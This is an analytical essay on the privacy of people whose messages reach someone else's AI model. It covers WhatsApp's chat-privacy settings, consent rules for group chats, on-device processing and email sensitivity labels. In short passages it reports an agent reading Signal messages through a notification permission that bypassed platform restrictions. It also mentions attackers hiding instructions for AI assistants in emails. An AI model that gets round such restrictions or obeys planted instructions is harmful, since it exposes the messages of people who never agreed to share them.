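To help present Gemini as Ben's tool, Google could cite its statement that it does not train generative models on Gmail content. But Google may use data to improve smart features, which could make it a separate listener under the capability test. OpenAI would have a similar problem if it trained on messages from a personal account connected to ChatGPT, though it could argue that it read the messages only after delivery.

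What software could do may therefore be enough to make its provider an eavesdropper under CIPA, but Wise held that this capability alone does not give someone standing. Ana could find evidence in Google's published terms of what the company is able to do with her email and still have no way to prove that Gemini had read it.

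## Proposed protections for the other party

A lawsuit can help Ana only after an assistant has read her message, and only if she can prove that it did. Researchers and campaigners have proposed protections that would work earlier. Some would reduce the number of assistants that read her messages or give her a say over those assistants. Others would limit what a company can do with the text.

### Off by default, one feature at a time

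Knodel and colleagues recommend that AI features in encrypted apps be off by default and that providers ask for consent to each feature separately. Each request would state which data the feature uses and whether messages stay encrypted. Agreeing to use the app would not count as agreeing to the assistant, and providers should consider asking separately for consent to training AI on users' data. Refusing would be as easy as accepting, and the provider would ask again periodically. EFF similarly says that AI built into phones and computers should never access encrypted conversations unless the user opts in.

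Asking users separately about summaries and training would help Ana, who writes to Ben, even if Ben likes his assistant. Suppose 15% of users want summaries, and a third of those would also allow training. If one switch covers both, 15% of the people Ana writes to allow training on their mail, compared with 5% if there are two switches. Asking users again later also helps if silence counts as a refusal, because the provider then turns off assistants that people have forgotten about.

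Because defaults strongly affect uptake, an off-by-default rule would probably protect more of Ana's one-to-one messages than any other proposal here. But every request for consent would go to Ben, not Ana. Knodel and colleagues suggest considering group consent but don't explain how it would work.

### Telling people that an assistant is there

A messaging app could put an icon beside the name of anyone whose assistant can read the chat. Ana would see the icon beside Ben's name before she wrote to him, and could phone him instead. Wellyanto and colleagues treat this kind of notice as the minimum that other people in a conversation should get.

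An icon is most useful while assistants are rare. If 5% of people use one, the icon would appear in about 40% of chats with ten other members, and Ana could choose where to share her news. If 90% use one, the icon would appear in nearly all of them, and she would soon stop noticing it. Default-on settings therefore make exposure more likely and notices less useful.

When people first opened Meta AI in WhatsApp, they saw a screen promising that "personal messages" are never sent to Meta. A user could easily think that this covered what she was about to type to the chatbot. Knodel and colleagues criticise the screen and want it to state plainly that the conversation goes to Meta without end-to-end encryption. An icon would also have to explain what the assistant reads and keeps, since Borges's friends could see Liv in their group without realising that it processed every message.

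Telling Ana about an assistant without giving her a way to refuse it could even weaken her legal position, because a US court might decide that someone who knew about the assistant and kept writing had implicitly consented to it.

### Refusing for one conversation

Wellyanto and colleagues propose that messaging platforms notify the other person, honour their refusal for that conversation, and let them withdraw permission later. They would make the platform responsible as well as the AI company, because the platform already connects both people.

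Since April 2025, WhatsApp has offered a partial version called Advanced Chat Privacy, which is off by default. When someone turns it on, nobody can export the chat or use Meta AI features in it, and phones stop saving its photos and videos automatically. Members can still take screenshots. EFF points out that anyone in the chat can also turn the setting off, although WhatsApp then shows a notice. A group administrator can prevent this by locking the group's settings, but a one-to-one chat has no such lock, so Ben can undo Ana's refusal by turning the setting off.

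Advanced Chat Privacy also leaves a gap for other companies' agents, which can connect to a WhatsApp account the same way a user's laptop does. In October 2026 WhatsApp began rolling out a replacement, Restricted Chat, to beta testers. It keeps a conversation on each person's main phone, with the drawback that neither person can read it on a computer. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out restricted chats on Android beta* (2026) reports that both people see a notice of the restriction in the chat. So far the test covers only one-to-one chats, and according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out the Restricted Chat feature on iOS beta* (2026), the restrictions apply only to people who have the latest version of the app.

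The restrictions announced for WhatsApp do not mention notifications, so an agent might still be able to read restricted chats through Android's notification permission. When Reuters tested Muse, the agent used that permission, which does not require a linked device, to read Signal messages. WABetaInfo, a site that follows WhatsApp's test versions, therefore probably overstates the protection when it tells users they can be confident that nobody in a restricted chat can pass messages through an unofficial tool.

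The ChatGPT plug-in for Apple's Messages is even harder for a platform to control. Sataua reports that it uses existing Mac permissions rather than a connection Apple built for it, so Messages has no obvious point at which to check whether Ana has refused. Wellyanto and colleagues conclude that no consent system on the platform could cover this kind of access. Apple may be an exception, because it makes both the messaging app and the operating system, and could enforce a refusal in the operating system. WhatsApp and Signal have much less control over what other software does on a Mac.

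Old messages raise a different problem, because many of the people in them may never answer a request for permission. The archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used involved 2,949 other people, many of whom will have changed their numbers, lost touch or died since. Suppose half of them answered a request, and nine in ten of those agreed. An assistant could then search the messages of about 1,330 people if silence counted as refusal, or about 2,800 if it counted as agreement. A platform that lets people refuse therefore has to choose a default for Ana as well as for Ben, and Wellyanto and colleagues leave that choice open.

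### Ten people and three rules

A group chat needs some way to combine its members' answers to a request for consent. Some philosophers of privacy argue that separate individual consents mean little when the information belongs to a group. Even so, it is at least feasible to ask everyone in a chat of ten people.

Suppose nine members of a group chat want an assistant that summarises it and Ana, the tenth, doesn't. The assistant will read her messages if any one member can enable it or if the group decides by majority vote. If any member can veto it, her messages stay private, but the other nine get no summaries.

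The table extends this to groups whose members have different views. Each member independently wants the assistant with the probability shown, and those who want it would turn it on if allowed. A majority means at least six votes. The last two columns give averages per group.

| Share who want it | Rule | Chance that the assistant runs | Members it reads against their wishes | Members who want it but go without |
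|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Any member may enable | Nearly 100% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 90% | Majority decides | 99.8% | 1.0 | Nearly 0 |
| 90% | Any member may veto | 35% | 0 | 5.5 |
| 20% | Any member may enable | 89% | 6.9 | 0 |
| 20% | Majority decides | 0.6% | Nearly 0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | Any member may veto | Nearly 0% | 0 | 2.0 |

Letting any member enable the assistant always burdens the people who object, and it works worst when the assistant is unpopular. At 20% support, two people on average get what they want while the assistant reads the messages of nearly seven others against their wishes. A majority vote prevents that, but it doesn't protect a lone objector in a group that likes the assistant. A veto protects her, but everyone else loses the assistant.

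Counting people doesn't measure how much each of them cares. If the summaries are worth $5 to each of the nine and Ana would lose $60 worth of privacy, a veto leaves the group $15 better off in total. If she would lose only $20 worth, it leaves them $25 worse off. The nine could also start a new chat without her, so Ana might lose her place in the conversation by using her veto.

Under WhatsApp's current rules, any member may call Meta AI into a chat unless someone has turned on Advanced Chat Privacy. Ordinary members have no veto, because any other member can turn that setting back off or, if the settings are locked, the administrator decides.

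As a compromise, the assistant could skip messages from anyone who has refused. The other nine would get summaries with gaps in them, and Ana would keep most of her privacy without stopping anyone else from using the assistant. A reply such as "Sorry to hear about the test, Ana" would still reveal her news to the assistant. For a popular assistant, this still seems fairer than making either Ana or the other nine give way entirely.

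### Limits that need nobody's consent

Technical limits on an assistant protect people who don't know it exists. They also protect people who are only mentioned in an email and so wouldn't see a consent screen.

Knodel and colleagues prefer running the model on Ben's own device because the text never leaves it, but this lowers the quality of the results. In *AI Assistants*, de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues explain that when they wrote, phones and laptops could run only lightweight models, so harder requests had to go to a server. Phones have improved, but the strongest models still run in data centres. Smaller models also leaked more in the group-chat tests.

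Protected hardware can run large models, and Apple and WhatsApp already use it. Its security depends on the design and manufacture of the chips, and researchers regularly find new weaknesses. For that reason, Knodel and colleagues do not want companies to describe it as end-to-end encryption. Homomorphic encryption would give stronger protection by letting a server calculate with data it can't read. For example, the server could add two encrypted numbers and return an encrypted total. But in 2024 it was far too slow for language models.

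Deleting the text straight after use removes a different risk. Paul Walsh, the security specialist who compared the ChatGPT plug-in to spyware, warned Sataua about a "side door" around encryption. If OpenAI holds a copy of a conversation that Apple can't read, hackers, dishonest employees and the police can try to get it from OpenAI. But Ana can't check whether a company has deleted the text, so this protection depends on audits and penalties.

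Ben loses almost nothing from a ban on training, since an assistant can summarise his mail without learning from it. Knodel and colleagues compare a trained model to a bundle of its training messages that any user can probe. Developers can add statistical noise during training so that no single message affects the model much, but only leaving a message out removes its effect entirely. If Ben allows training and Ana has not, the provider would have to remove her messages and any of his replies that quote them or, more simply, leave out the whole thread.

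Removing names protects third parties less than it seems to. Wellyanto and colleagues removed other people's names from the archive behind their chatbot, and a researcher watched every game, ready to stop it if the chatbot revealed anything about a third party. It never did, but the games lasted ten minutes at most and concerned invented emergencies, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so the chatbot had little reason to mention anyone's friends. Wellyanto and colleagues also acknowledge that removing names can stop a system from recalling useful information. If Ben asks what Ana said about her medical test, an assistant may not find the message once her name has been removed. The message would still contain the medical details, and someone who knows her might recognise her from them. De Alfaro and colleagues point out that filters of this kind protect only what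 somebody has defined as sensitive in advance.

Bans on retention and training are therefore the easiest protections to justify applying to everyone's messages automatically, because they take so little away from the user. Some legal scholars would go further by giving companies duties that don't depend on consent. Daniel Solove has proposed duties of loyalty and of respect for people's reasonable expectations, and Jack Balkin would have companies act as fiduciaries, much as lawyers do for clients. Ana would benefit only if the company owed these duties to her as well as to Ben.

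### What a refusal can cost other people

Asking everyone for consent would produce many requests. Suppose Ana belongs to 20 group chats, each with ten other members, and a quarter of those people use an assistant. She would face 50 requests, or 150 if each assistant had three features that needed separate permission, and more whenever the permissions came up for renewal. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites earlier studies showing that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. It also tested five commercial agents and found that most either asked their users constantly or let another AI model approve actions with little explanation. Those users had at least chosen the product, so Ana would have even less reason to read the requests carefully.

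Letting people set a preference once, for all their conversations, would remove most of the requests for consent. It would also be cruder, since someone may not mind an assistant reading their lunch plans but may object to it reading more sensitive messages.

A stronger objection is that a refusal lets the sender control how Ben reads his own mail. A fraudster could mark a message as off limits to the assistant that might have warned Ben about it. A harasser could make it harder for a victim to search hundreds of messages for evidence. Companies might attach a refusal to every email they send to make people open them. Any workable system would need exceptions for security checks, and probably for bulk mail.

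Some people also need software to read messages. If Ben is blind, has dyslexia or is reading in his second language, he might need a summary or a translation to take part in the group. Blocking AI agents could affect him even if he doesn't use one. The ChatGPT plug-in requires the Mac's Accessibility permission, which also supports software for disabled people, so a platform that blocked agents from using that permission could break those tools. Limiting a refusal to processing outside Ben's device would avoid much of this conflict, because a reading aid that runs on his phone would still work and Ana's text would not reach another company.

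Refusing AI processing can also show anyone who sees the refusal that a message is more likely to be sensitive. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 messages are sensitive, and that people refuse AI processing for 30 of those and for 19 of the other 950. Then 61% of the messages with a refusal are sensitive, compared with 5% of all messages. WhatsApp's *Introducing Advanced Chat Privacy* (2025) suggests using the setting for health support groups and community organising, which makes its use a stronger sign that a chat is sensitive. If protection were on for everyone by default, it would reveal nothing, as with default encryption.

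People can also misunderstand what refusing does. According to WABetaInfo, Advanced Chat Privacy led some users to think their chats were unprotected unless they turned it on, and WhatsApp's new name for the setting is meant to make its purpose clearer. Maldita.es published *Es falso que la IA de Meta pueda acceder a "todos" tus* (2026), a Spanish fact-check of the chain-letter rumour about Meta AI and this setting, in February and was still updating it in October.

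### Why email is harder

WhatsApp makes the app at both ends of a conversation, so it can show Ana a notice and make Ben's copy of the app respect her refusal. No company controls email in this way. Ana's provider would have to attach her refusal to the message in a form that every other provider recognised. Gmail and any other software that reads Ben's mail, such as his phone's notification summaries and a chatbot connected to his account, would then have to obey it. If each of these three independently had an 80% chance of respecting the refusal, there would be only a 51% chance that all of them did. Ben's reply might also quote Ana's message without the refusal attached.

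Something similar already works within Microsoft's products. An organisation that uses Microsoft's email and office software can attach a label that encrypts a message or file and limits what the recipient may do with it. Microsoft states that its assistant, Copilot, can summarise such an item only if the user has the right to extract its contents as well as view them. A sender can therefore let a colleague read something without letting Copilot summarise it. This is close to what Ana needs, but it depends on Microsoft's system, and she has a personal account with another provider.

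Labels can also disable more than the sender intended. Microsoft has a separate label setting that stops its online services from analysing content. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) reports that the setting also turns off suggested replies, text predictions and, in one version of Outlook, some checks that stop people from sending confidential data by mistake.

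Notice is difficult in email too, because Ana needs it before she sends anything. An automatic reply from Ben's mailbox would arrive too late. Her mail program could check with Gmail whether an assistant reads mail at Ben's address, but then so could anyone else with the address. Attackers who hide instructions for AI assistants in emails could use this to find targets. Gmail could limit the check to people the mailbox's owner already corresponds with, which would cover Ana but not a patient writing to a doctor for the first time.
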